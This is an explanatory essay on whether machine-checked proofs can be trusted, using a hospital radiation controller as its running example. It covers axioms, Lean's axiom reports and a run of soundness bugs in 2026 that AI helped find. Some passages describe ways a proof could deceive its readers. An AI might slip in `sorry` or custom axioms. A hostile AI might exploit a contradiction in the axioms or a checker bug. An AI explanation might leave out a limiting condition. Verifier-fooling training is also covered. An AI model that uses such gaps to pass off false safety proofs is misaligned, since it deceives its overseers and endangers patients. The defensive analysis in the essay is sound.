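Proofs about programs get no such treatment. They are long, dull and about one particular program, so nobody explains them to a friend, generalises them or teaches them to students. De Millo and colleagues concluded that one either believes such a proof blindly or doesn't believe it, and that program verification "is bound to fail". (James Fetzer's objection that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine does is a separate matter.)

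They were right about how mathematicians find errors. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap, which took Wiles another year to repair. Readers can also be more confident in a long proof than a simple calculation of error rates suggests. If each step of a thousand-step argument had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step was right would be only 37%. *Epistemic Phase Transitions* (2020), which analyses 48 machine-aided proofs in Coq, models a reader who combines deduction with abduction, which means believing a claim more because it would explain other things the reader believes. At realistic error rates, this reader's belief in the whole argument can jump quickly from doubt to near-certainty. This explains how mathematicians come to feel sure of long proofs. It doesn't show that their confidence is justified, since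 Kempe's flawed proof convinced people for eleven years.

Pollack agreed that proofs earn belief through social mechanisms, but argued that formal proofs have such mechanisms too. Anyone who doubts a formal proof can check it with another program, preferably one written by different people, just as the third group of topologists settled the dispute by doing the work again. People can also review the checkers themselves, and a checker gains credibility as more people use it on more proofs. The hospital's proof may never interest anyone outside the hospital, but the checker that accepts it can have thousands of users, many of them eager to find a mistake in it. Wide use still doesn't guarantee that a checker is correct. In 2026, people and AI systems found faults in Lean's checkers that years of use had not exposed.

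Pollack, like Lean's manual, separated the question of whether a proof is valid from the question of what its theorem means. He left the second question to people, who have to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, but not the proof.

### How computer checks settled two disputed proofs

Appel and Haken's original programs did not produce a formal proof. They were written for one problem, and a sceptic had to trust them or write new ones. Appel thought writing new ones was easy enough, and called such a proof "easily replicable". In the 1980s an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, checked some of the details and found an error, which Appel and Haken repaired. Pollack (1998), in *computer proofs*, insists on distinguishing a computer that checks a derivation in a formal system from one that does some other part of the work. In his 1997 paper he had suggested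 turning the second kind into the first by formally proving that a program tests the patterns correctly and then running it inside the proof assistant. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq by 2005. According to Live Science, this and a simpler computer-assisted proof from 1997 brought almost universal acceptance.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of the usual pyramid of oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. The proof first went through the full social process of mathematical review. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations and had no energy left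 to continue.

Hales responded by starting a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. According to Yu and Jia, the proof has roughly half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of basic steps. At their suggested reading speed of a thousand steps an hour, one person would need centuries to read it.

The referees had more to check than people could manage, although they had found no error that they couldn't resolve. More referees would probably have had the same trouble. Flyspeck is therefore good evidence against the claim that people must either take a long formal proof on faith or reject it. But the Kepler conjecture is a favourable case, because anyone who knows some geometry can understand its statement, while specifications for software are often much harder to read.

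### The objection returns in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) is the response that most directly renews the objection DeMillo and Lipton made in 1979 with Alan Perlis, who died in 1990. They argue that AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce while human attention remains scarce, so the proofs worth reading will be hard to find among the many that go unread. They hold that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

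They make three arguments, about specification, regress and utility. An AI may formalise the wrong problem and so prove the wrong statement flawlessly. A checker is software that runs on other software, so it needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it, without end. Even a correct proof is of little use to mathematicians if they can't learn anything from it, and the checker's output shows only whether the proof was verified.

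Some of DeMillo and Lipton's claims go too far. They say that a user of a Lean proof must trust the AI's reasoning, among other things, but how the AI produced the proof doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it. They cite manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised because of errors, but only 162 of the 722 had Lean proofs, and an error in any of the other 560 is not evidence against Lean checking. They also predict that formal provers will never succeed with truly interesting theorems. The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were already counterexamples, and *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a September blog post, reports that Anthropic had just formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

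Their point about specifications applies to software as much as to mathematics, but their point about utility depends on what someone needs from the proof. A graduate student looking for new techniques gets almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer, but a reliable one is enough for the hospital, which wants to know whether any sequence of inputs can put the beam at full power without the filter.

DeMillo and Lipton are more moderate at the end, where they say they do not want to outlaw Lean proofs and accept that machine-generated proofs and Lean checks offer grounds for rational inference. As a test, they propose that an AI company choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and defend its definitions. A hospital could ask much the same of a manufacturer. The manufacturer's representative could explain what "filter out"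 means, or why the invariant rules out an accident, without having read ten million steps.

### Knowing that, knowing why, and noticing a mistake

People who argue about unread proofs often want different things from them. Some want to know that the statement is true, some want to know why it is true, and some want a chance to notice that it is the wrong statement to prove. A person who reads a proof carefully may get all three. A proof checker can only show that the statement is true, and only if everything in its trusted base is right.

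People can learn why a theorem is true decades after learning that it is true. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that a proof that appeared in 2026 gave mathematicians important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines they use to represent maps, long after they had become sure of the theorem. Engineers most need to know why a machine is safe when something about it changes. Suppose the hospital replaces the sensor on the filter's lock with one that responds a twentieth of a second later. An engineer who understands the invariant can pick out the clauses that depend on the sensor's timing, while one who has only the checker's verdict knows that the old proof no longer applies and has to ask the AI for another. If the AI finds one and the specification is still right, the machine is as safe as before, so the hospital can manage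 without knowing why, though it will depend more on the AI.

The chance to notice a wrong statement is harder to give up. DeMillo and Lipton use the example of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which holds that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. The formula works for a cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubic hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over proofs and counterexamples for about a century before they defined which solids the formula covers.

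A proof checker would have helped Euler with part of this. If his definition had allowed picture frames but his proof had tacitly assumed there were none, the checker would have rejected the step that needed that assumption. But a definition can also be too narrow. If someone defined "solid" to include only pyramids, the checker would accept a proof of Euler's formula that covered only pyramids, whereas a human reader might notice that the proof left out cubes.

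The same could happen at the hospital. Suppose the specification covers every sequence of inputs "in which the two filter sensors agree". The proof would then not cover what happens when they disagree. The checker would still accept it, but an engineer who read it might notice the gap. Pollack is right that the engineer could have found the problem from the specification alone. However, people overlook things, and reading the proof gives them a second chance to catch the mistake.

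### Making machine proofs readable

Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that people can survey some formal proofs, and the designers of the languages Mizar and Isar set out to make proofs legible. In these languages the author writes the intermediate claims in order, so a reader can see what each part establishes. Many other formal proofs consist of commands to search procedures, and a reader has to run them to find out what they prove.

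The proof about the water tank would be easy to read in such a language. It would state the invariant and four short lemmas, and leave the arithmetic to the machine. The AI could present the hospital's proof in the same way, with 250 named clauses and a sentence explaining the purpose of each. The engineers could read that in days instead of a year. They would then have global surveyability, and the checker would verify the remaining steps.

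This works less well when the difficulty lies in the calculations. In a mailing-list discussion that included Makarius (2016), Mark Adams agreed that readable proof scripts give mathematicians added assurance but pointed out that they don't help much with highly automated steps. Much of Flyspeck consists of these steps, especially where it proves long lists of inequalities. A reader can see which inequality the machine proved but can't see why it holds.

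Another approach is to shorten the proof. In 2025 Alex Gu and colleagues trained a language model called ProofOptimizer to simplify Lean proofs, using Lean to check that each shorter version still worked. It cut the length of AI-written proofs by 87% on a benchmark of competition problems, and by 49% on much harder proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A cut of 87% in the hospital's proof would still leave the engineer with 45 days of reading. A shorter proof is also not always clearer, since replacing twenty explicit lines with one call to a search procedure gives the reader less information. Yu and Jia add that some theorems have no substantially shorter proof within a given system, and they consider it plausible that AI provers already produce proofs of this kind.

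Developers can also train an AI to write in a way that people can check more easily. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained the model against a smaller one that acted as a verifier. In some rounds the large model had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in others it had to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. As training went on, people working under a time limit were more accurate at judging the solutions meant to help them, but they also missed more errors in the solutions meant to deceive them. These results may not carry over from grade-school problems to proofs with ten million steps.

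Yu and Jia want readability to become a requirement. Their "Human Understandability" principle demands that every proof *P* have an approximation that a given reader or machine can verify. The approximation must cost no more to check than the verifier's budget β allows, and its meaning must differ from the original by no more than the verifier's tolerance δ. A person might get a summary of the central argument, with cryptographic hashes in place of the parts left out. (A hash is a short code computed from a text, which changes if anyone alters the text.)

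The hashes would show that nobody had replaced the missing parts, but not whether those parts are correct. If one of the hospital's ten million steps were wrong, an engineer who checked a random thousand would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. So a machine still has to check the complete proof. Yu and Jia concede that there is no standard measure of how far a summary's meaning differs from the original, and that some proofs may have no summary that is both short enough for people and accurate enough to be worth reading.

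The easiest option is to ask an AI to explain the proof in plain English, but the explanation can be wrong even when the proof is right, because the checker has checked only the formal proof. Readers are also poor judges of such explanations. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that bad writing used to reveal bad mathematicians, and that this signal no longer works because AI's answers always look convincing. One partial test is to give the explanation to another AI that has not seen the proof, and ask it to build a new formal proof from the explanation alone. Success would suggest that the explanation contains a workable argument, although the second AI might have ignored it and found its own.

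A false explanation can't make the checker accept an invalid proof, but it can still do harm if the engineers read it instead of the specification. For example, an AI might prove the hospital's machine safe only for cases where both sensors agree, then write three clear pages about why the beam never fires without the filter, without mentioning that condition.

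## What must we assume about the axioms?

An accepted proof shows only that the hospital's specification follows from certain axioms, and any statement follows from contradictory axioms. The hospital therefore needs a reason to think its axioms are consistent.

Most formal proofs start from one of three foundations:

- ZFC set theory treats every mathematical object as a set and has axioms about which sets exist. It took its present form in the 1920s, and Metamath's main library uses it.
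- Higher-order logic lets "for every" range over properties and functions as well as individual objects. Most work in Isabelle uses it.
- Lean's type theory is the one described earlier, in which statements are types. Rocq uses a close relative.

Lean's users normally add three standard axioms to the rules in the kernel:

- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
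- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) applies when someone groups objects by a relation, and makes related objects equal in the new type. In this way 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- Choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies a member of any type that has at least one. As Lean Forward, a set of course notes, explains, it also implies that for every statement *p*, either *p* or "not *p*" is true.

Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* (2025) that the bare theory in Lean's kernel is less well studied than the theory with these axioms. The list of axioms is short partly because Lean builds other assumptions into its rules. In Boldt's *What can we prove* (2025), an online discussion, David Sampson gives the example that zero exists and that every whole number has a successor. Textbook arithmetic has axioms for both, but Lean includes them in its definition of the natural numbers.

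### What logicians have proved about consistency

Nobody can prove these foundations consistent without assuming something else, but logicians have proved that some are consistent if others are. ZFC is strong enough to prove that higher-order logic is consistent. Proving Lean consistent takes a stronger assumption, that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets.

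Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and each universe contains the ones below it. In earlier work on Lean 3, Carneiro interpreted the universes as sets whose sizes are inaccessible cardinals. This let him prove that Lean is consistent if ZFC stays consistent after adding, for each whole number *n*, the axiom that there are *n* inaccessible cardinals. Benjamin Werner had already proved a result in the other direction, so Lean and this extended set theory are equiconsistent, meaning that a contradiction in either would mean a contradiction in both. Lee and Werner's *Proof-Irrelevant Model of CC with Predicative Induction and Judgmental Equality* (2011) builds a model of a type theory similar to Rocq's from ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and countably many inaccessible cardinals.

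Since Carneiro's analysis, Lean 4 has added new ways to define data types and a new rule for when two structures are equal, and Carneiro says his original proof no longer applies directly. Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation covers some of the changes. Carneiro also found an error in his own proof that every expression has essentially one type. The consistency result does not depend on that claim, but the error shows that people can make mistakes in proofs about a proof assistant, as in any others.

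### Why a safety proof needs only consistency

Kang and Kim show that, for a safety specification, it is enough that the hospital's axioms are consistent. The hospital doesn't need an assurance that everything they prove is true. Let Safe(*P*) be the statement ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*), which means that no run of the program *P* violates its specification.

Suppose that a set of axioms *T* proves Safe(*P*), but that Safe(*P*) is false.

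1. Since Safe(*P*) is false, there is a particular input *x*<sub>0</sub> and a particular number of steps *s*<sub>0</sub> for which Viol(*P*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>) is true.
2. Anyone can confirm this by running *P* on *x*<sub>0</sub> for *s*<sub>0</sub> steps. This is a finite calculation, and *T* can prove the result of any finite calculation. So *T* proves Viol(*P*, *x*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>).
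3. One violation is enough to refute Safe(*P*), so *T* also proves ¬Safe(*P*).
4. *T* now proves both Safe(*P*) and ¬Safe(*P*), so it is inconsistent.

Therefore, if *T* is consistent and proves a safety statement of this form, the statement is true. The second step requires only that *T* include Robinson arithmetic, a few basic axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. All three foundations include it.

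Suppose a checker had accepted the AI's proof, but 212 keystrokes could still bring the modelled controller to full power with the filter out. An engineer could record what each instruction did after each keystroke and turn this record into a formal proof that the forbidden state occurs. Combining this with the AI's proof would give a proof of False. If the checker had made no mistake, the engineer would have found a contradiction in the foundations of mathematics.

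The argument doesn't work for every kind of specification. Suppose the hospital also requires that the beam eventually switch off after the operator presses "stop". No finite run can refute this, because a beam that is still on after an hour might switch off a second later. Consistent axioms could therefore prove the statement even if it were false. A deadline, which the patient needs anyway, solves the problem. If the beam must switch off within 200 milliseconds, a single run can show a violation, and consistency is enough again.

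### What a system cannot prove about itself

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about consistent axioms that a computer can list and that include enough arithmetic. The first, which Barkley Rosser strengthened slightly in 1936, is that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from such axioms. The second is that such axioms cannot prove their own consistency. Both theorems apply to ZFC, higher-order logic and Lean, provided these are consistent.

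Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the hospital would learn nothing from the proof, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent.

A stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the standard example. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, then ZFC is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC cannot prove that one exists. Mathematicians who want to use one must add its existence as an axiom. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory related to Lean's, with "*p* or not *p*" but without the axiom of choice, proves that ZF is consistent. *New Foundations is consistent* describes a project that used Lean to build the model needed to prove the consistency of New Foundations, a set theory that Willard Quine proposed in 1937. Each of these proofs assumes that the stronger system is consistent,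 and proving that requires a still stronger one. For the same reason, Carneiro does not expect to prove Lean's soundness in Lean without further assumptions, though he can prove a good deal about his checker.

Gödel's second theorem also shows that axioms can be consistent but wrong. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding "ZFC is inconsistent" as an axiom creates no contradiction. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that the resulting theory is equiconsistent with ZFC, but that a proof in it would hardly persuade anyone. By Kang and Kim's argument, any safety statement the theory proved would still be true. But the theory also proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually stop, when the program would actually run forever.

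Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which rules out this kind of discrepancy between Lean and set theory for those statements. People who accept those axioms should therefore accept Lean proofs that the beam eventually switches off and that it never fires without the filter. Bresolin and Mamino use Carneiro's description of Lean's theory, so their result may need the same updating for Lean 4 as his.

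### One old assumption or many new ones

Without proofs, the hospital must separately assume that each machine it buys is safe, and support that assumption with whatever tests the manufacturer ran. Kang and Kim point out that with proofs, all the machines depend on the same assumption, that *T* is consistent, which people have studied for a century. Every mathematician who works within *T* has had a chance to run into a contradiction, while nobody outside the manufacturer has had much chance to find a fault in its new controller.

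Mathematicians have studied ZFC for a century, but Lean's type theory is much younger. Carneiro's and Werner's work links it to set theory, and its strength beyond ZFC depends on assuming inaccessible cardinals. The philosopher Penelope Maddy has surveyed mathematicians' reasons for accepting such cardinals, which fall short of proof.

Contradictions have also turned up in serious proposals. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they were contradictory. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it a year later. Lean has separate universes to avoid that contradiction. People found both contradictions within ten years, which is encouraging for systems that have lasted longer, but these examples leave out any contradictions that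 no one has found.

Sharing axioms is also a risk, because a contradiction in them would undermine every proof that used them, whereas a faulty controller would force only one manufacturer to recall its machines. A hostile AI that found the contradiction first could use it to prove any program safe. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that the axioms contain no such contradiction when they argue that no AI can prove a mathematical falsehood.

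The hospital can reduce this risk by asking for proofs from weaker axioms. The proof about the water tank needs little more than induction over the whole numbers, so it works in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. ZFC proves that these axioms are consistent. Most facts about controllers probably don't need inaccessible cardinals either. However, removing the stronger assumptions from an existing Lean proof is hard, because Lean uses universes throughout, so a hospital that wants a proof from weaker axioms should ask for one at the start.

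### Must an unprovable safety property be violable?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a proof can make people safe and that a system without one is dangerous. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his two incompleteness theorems. Under this theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies them. Because even the largest computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

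The completeness theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion. It implies that a safety statement with no proof is false in some model of the axioms, but that model may not describe any real machine. Any consistent axioms for arithmetic also fit structures with additional "numbers", each larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In one of these structures, a program can violate its specification after such a "number" of steps, even though it never does after an ordinary number of steps.

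For example, a controller with unlimited memory could go through every possible text in order and fire the beam without the filter only if it finds a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this controller never fires the beam, so it is safe. But ZFC cannot prove that it is safe, because that would amount to proving ZFC's own consistency. Adding an axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists would make the proof possible, but someone could then write a similar controller that searches for a contradiction in the enlarged set of axioms.

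Tegmark and Omohundro's remark about finite states rules out this example, because no real controller has unlimited memory. Their claim is correct for a finite machine with an exact description, and we can show this without Gödel. We can start with the machine's possible starting states, add every state it can reach from them in one step, and repeat until no new states appear, which must happen because the machine has finitely many states. If the finished list includes the forbidden state, some sequence of inputs leads to it. If not, the list is an invariant, because it contains every starting state, no step leads out of it, and it excludes the forbidden state. Writing out the list and checking each step then gives a proof of safety.

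But that proof may be far too long to use. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A good invariant can make the proof much shorter, as it did for the water tank, but probably not for every machine. If every safe finite machine had a safety proof no longer than some fixed power of the size of the machine's description, two classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different.

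So even for a finite machine, an AI's failure to find a proof doesn't show that the controller has a fault. If there is a fault, finding it may take longer than any attacker has. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that the hospital shouldn't rely on a controller without a proof against a powerful adversary. But their argument shows, at most, that people may never know a system is safe without a proof, not that a system needs a proof to be safe.

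### Axioms added by the author

So far the axioms have been ones that many people share. But in Lean, the author of a proof can add another axiom in one line, and the kernel will accept any theorem that follows from it. An AI that can't prove one of the hospital's 250 clauses could declare it an axiom instead.

Placeholders work in a similar way. Someone who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap, and Lean fills it with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which "can be used to prove anything", according to Lean's manual. Lean normally warns about a `sorry` in the theorem itself, but according to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's editor still shows the blue double tick beside a theorem when the gap is in another theorem it depends on.

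The remedy is an axiom report. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem uses, including those it inherits from other theorems. If the hospital's theorem were called `beam_safe`, a good report would read:

`'beam_safe' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`

If `sorryAx` appeared in that list, the proof would be incomplete, even if only one of its ten million steps was missing.

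| Entry in the report | Where it comes from | What the theorem depends on |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | Lean's standard axioms | The usual theory and nothing more |
| `sorryAx` | A placeholder or an unfinished proof | A gap that nobody has filled |
| `Lean.trustCompiler`, or since Lean 4.29 a separate axiom for each computation | A calculation that Lean ran as compiled code | The compiler and the code it ran, as well as the kernel |
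| Any other name | An axiom that an author declared | Whether that axiom is acceptable |

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion begun by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recounts that a reader found invalid proofs in April 2025 among those published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. A bug in an older version of Lean meant that a failed search command could fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry` without warning. The proofs looked complete, but `#print axioms` would have listed the placeholder.

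A custom axiom can be legitimate, for example when it stands for a published theorem that would take years to formalise. Rute accepts this, but he reckons every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By this rule of thumb, ten added axioms would make it about a thousand times as hard.

Kang and Kim's argument implies that the hospital's safety statement is still true if the enlarged set of axioms used to prove it is consistent. But suppose the AI adds the axiom that a certain timer never fires while the filter is moving, and the controller's code allows the timer to do so. Some run of the code then refutes the axiom, so the enlarged set is inconsistent and every statement follows from it. Nobody has studied the AI's new axiom, so the century of work on ZFC doesn't help, and the hospital again has to make a new assumption for each machine.

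Compiled calculations are harder to judge. The kernel can do a calculation itself, but this may be slow, so Lean also lets authors run it as an ordinary compiled program and accept the answer as an axiom. Anyone relying on the proof must then trust the compiler and any faster code that library authors have substituted for the original definitions. If the compiled code and the kernel give different answers, an author can use the difference to prove something false. External checkers cannot check these steps because they don't have Lean's compiler.

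Up to version 4.28, Lean's axiom report showed only that a proof relied on the compiler somewhere. Since version 4.29, Lean's standard commands for compiled calculations create a separate axiom for each calculation, so a reader can see which results came from compiled code. Voss recounts that when the company Harmonic published proofs of Olympiad problems in July 2025, Kim Morrison had to go through the proofs' uses of compiled calculation by hand. She found them acceptable but a bit scary. The hospital could avoid that work by accepting only proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

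An axiom report is reliable only if the software that produces it has not been tampered with. Voss lists several tricks that produced a proof of False without any suspicious axiom in the report, including one from 2023 that used Lean's programming features to bypass the usual checks. For a proof from an untrusted AI, the hospital should therefore run a separate checker on the exported proof and specify which axioms it will allow. The axiom report also omits assumptions in the theorem's statement, such as a condition that both filter sensors agree.

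## How often have proof checkers accepted false proofs?

When someone has derived a contradiction in an established proof assistant without adding an axiom, the cause has usually been a bug in the checker rather than a flaw in its logical foundations. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. Programmers usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, which is a contradiction. They could then use that contradiction to "prove" that the hospital's beam never fires without the filter.

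In December 2025, Bolan and colleagues called soundness bugs in Lean's kernel "rare but not entirely non-existent". Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs, most of them in the kernel.

### The record among honest users

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts about one soundness error per decade in it. People have found roughly one a year in Rocq. Carneiro reports that nobody had found one in the kernel of Lean 3, but that some were introduced in Lean 4 with features that made its kernel faster. One, found in 2022, was a fault in the kernel's arithmetic that an independent checker did not share. Carneiro's attempt to prove a checker correct exposed another.

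These figures include only the faults people noticed, so they don't show which system has the fewest. A system with more users, or with developers who publish every fault, will have a longer list.

Proof checkers can get even simple operations wrong. In a discussion with Schmalz on Isabelle's mailing list, one participant wrote that most systems for higher-order logic, perhaps all of them, had at some stage had trouble with operations such as substitution. The statement "for every number *x*, some number *y* is larger than *x*" is true, so one may replace *x* by any number. Replacing it by 5 gives "some number *y* is larger than 5", which is true. But replacing it by the variable *y* gives "some number *y* is larger than *y*", which is false. A correct checker renames one of the variables first. If its programmer forgot this step, the checker would still handle most proofs correctly, because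 authors seldom reuse a name in this way, so the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

Such faults seem to have done little harm. In an exchange that Carneiro (2016) quotes in *Talk on Formal Verification*, Paulson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false, and that users had generally recognised the software errors themselves. In the discussion with Schmalz, he said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, though he had seen many pieces spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

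Paulson might not have noticed a false theorem that nobody used. But a fault in the checker rarely leads honest users to a wrong answer, because they mostly try to prove things that are true. They also want to know if something has gone wrong, so they will report a suspicious result instead of relying on it.

### An AI looks for faults

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with hints from experts, to search several kernels for faults for about 72 hours. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in Carneiro's lean4lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. At the earlier rate of discovery, Rocq's users would have needed about seven years to find seven such proofs.

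Stérin cautioned that the hints were unequal across systems, so his totals can't be used to rank them. An expert who knows where a kernel is weak can direct the search there, while a search of another kernel without such advice may find nothing. But his result shows that, after years of ordinary use, three checkers still had faults that an AI could find in days.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued publicly for trusting it that same month. Claude had found no faults in the official kernel, which seemed to support him, though that result also depended on the model and the hints it was given. Within six months, people using newer models had found several faults in that kernel. Unless all of these were introduced after Claude's check in March, Claude had missed some of them.

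### The Lean faults of summer 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The kernel omitted a check on one kind of definition, so a malicious program could get it to accept a proof of any statement. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and the attack required such a program to run in the same process as the kernel. The developers pointed out that a malicious program running there already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

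For proofs from people who may be dishonest, they recommend a tool called comparator, which Hulin's fault did not affect. Comparator processes the untrusted file in isolation, exports the resulting proof, and checks it against a trusted copy of the statement. The author's programs therefore never run alongside the kernel that makes the final check.

The next fault did affect comparator. It came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

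De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes two unrelated faults, one in Lean's kernel and one in the older version of nanoda. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions of new data types. Nanoda checked that part, but the older version omitted a different test. The "disproof" contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and the older nanoda accepted. Carneiro's lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because he had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions.

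Nanoda's developer had fixed its fault about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a developer who worked on the repair, suggested that both faults surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long "disproof" to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day. In the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), they also urged anyone who checks proofs from untrusted authors to update nanoda. A hospital that had used comparator with the older nanoda could have accepted a false proof that its machine was safe, despite following the recommended procedure and adding a second checker.

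More fixes followed in August. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list three further soundness bugs and one suspected case, along with several precautionary checks. One of the three bugs could also affect proofs checked with comparator, unless people also used an external checker such as nanoda. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) included more fixes to the kernel and the runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. The developers encouraged everyone with an earlier version to upgrade.

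According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of False:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons to save time, but in some cases a stored result could change the outcome of a later comparison. An OpenAI agent used this to build two different proofs of False. Nanoda rejects both.
- A test in the kernel returned "no" for some malformed expressions that it should have rejected, and this disabled a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too, though Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the fault.
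- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the memory that the kernel was using. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime did not have this problem.

| Release | Soundness bugs fixed for the first time | What they meant for someone checking an untrusted proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | 1 | Comparator gave protection |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | 1 | Comparator did not give protection, but an up-to-date nanoda did |
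| 4.33.0, 10 August | 3 | Comparator gave protection against two, and the third required an external checker as well |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | 3 | Nanoda caught one and missed one, and the third affected only kernels built on Lean's runtime |

The developers fixed all eight in 54 days. The number of discoveries depends on how many people are searching and how good their tools are, and both had changed, so the fixes don't mean that Lean was getting worse at that rate. They also don't mean that eight published theorems were false. According to the notes for 4.34.0, each of its three faults occurs only with a deliberately constructed input, and matters to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to those who only check their own work.

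None of this casts doubt on Lean's axioms. According to the postmortem, the Collatz fault was a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Kang and Kim cite the faults in 4.32.1 and 4.34.0 as practical failures of their first condition, that the checker must be sound.

### Faults around the kernel

The runtime fault shows that a kernel can give a wrong verdict even if its own source code is correct. The kernel also uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean's developers now require GMP 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean's results unsound in unusual cases. The runtime and GMP are both part of the trusted base, but someone who read only the kernel's code would not see them.

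Other faults affect what goes into the kernel or what people conclude from its result. The security company Trail of Bits reported one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). While using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of reviewing code, its staff found that one of Lean's text-handling functions could return different results depending on whether Lean evaluated its definition or ran it as compiled code. They used this disagreement to derive a contradiction, and then to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's genuine formalisation. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue ticks for the false proof.

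Trail of Bits stresses that the fault was not in the kernel. The proof relied on a compiled calculation, which the axiom report listed as an extra axiom, so the hospital would have rejected the proof if it accepted only the three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after it was reported, and the disagreement itself after five days.

A proof's author can mislead readers without exploiting a fault in the proof checker. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows how to give a familiar symbol a new meaning so that Lean accepts and displays the theorem "1 + 0 = 0". The theorem is true under the new meaning, so the kernel is right to accept it, but the officially supported tools he tried did not reveal the change.

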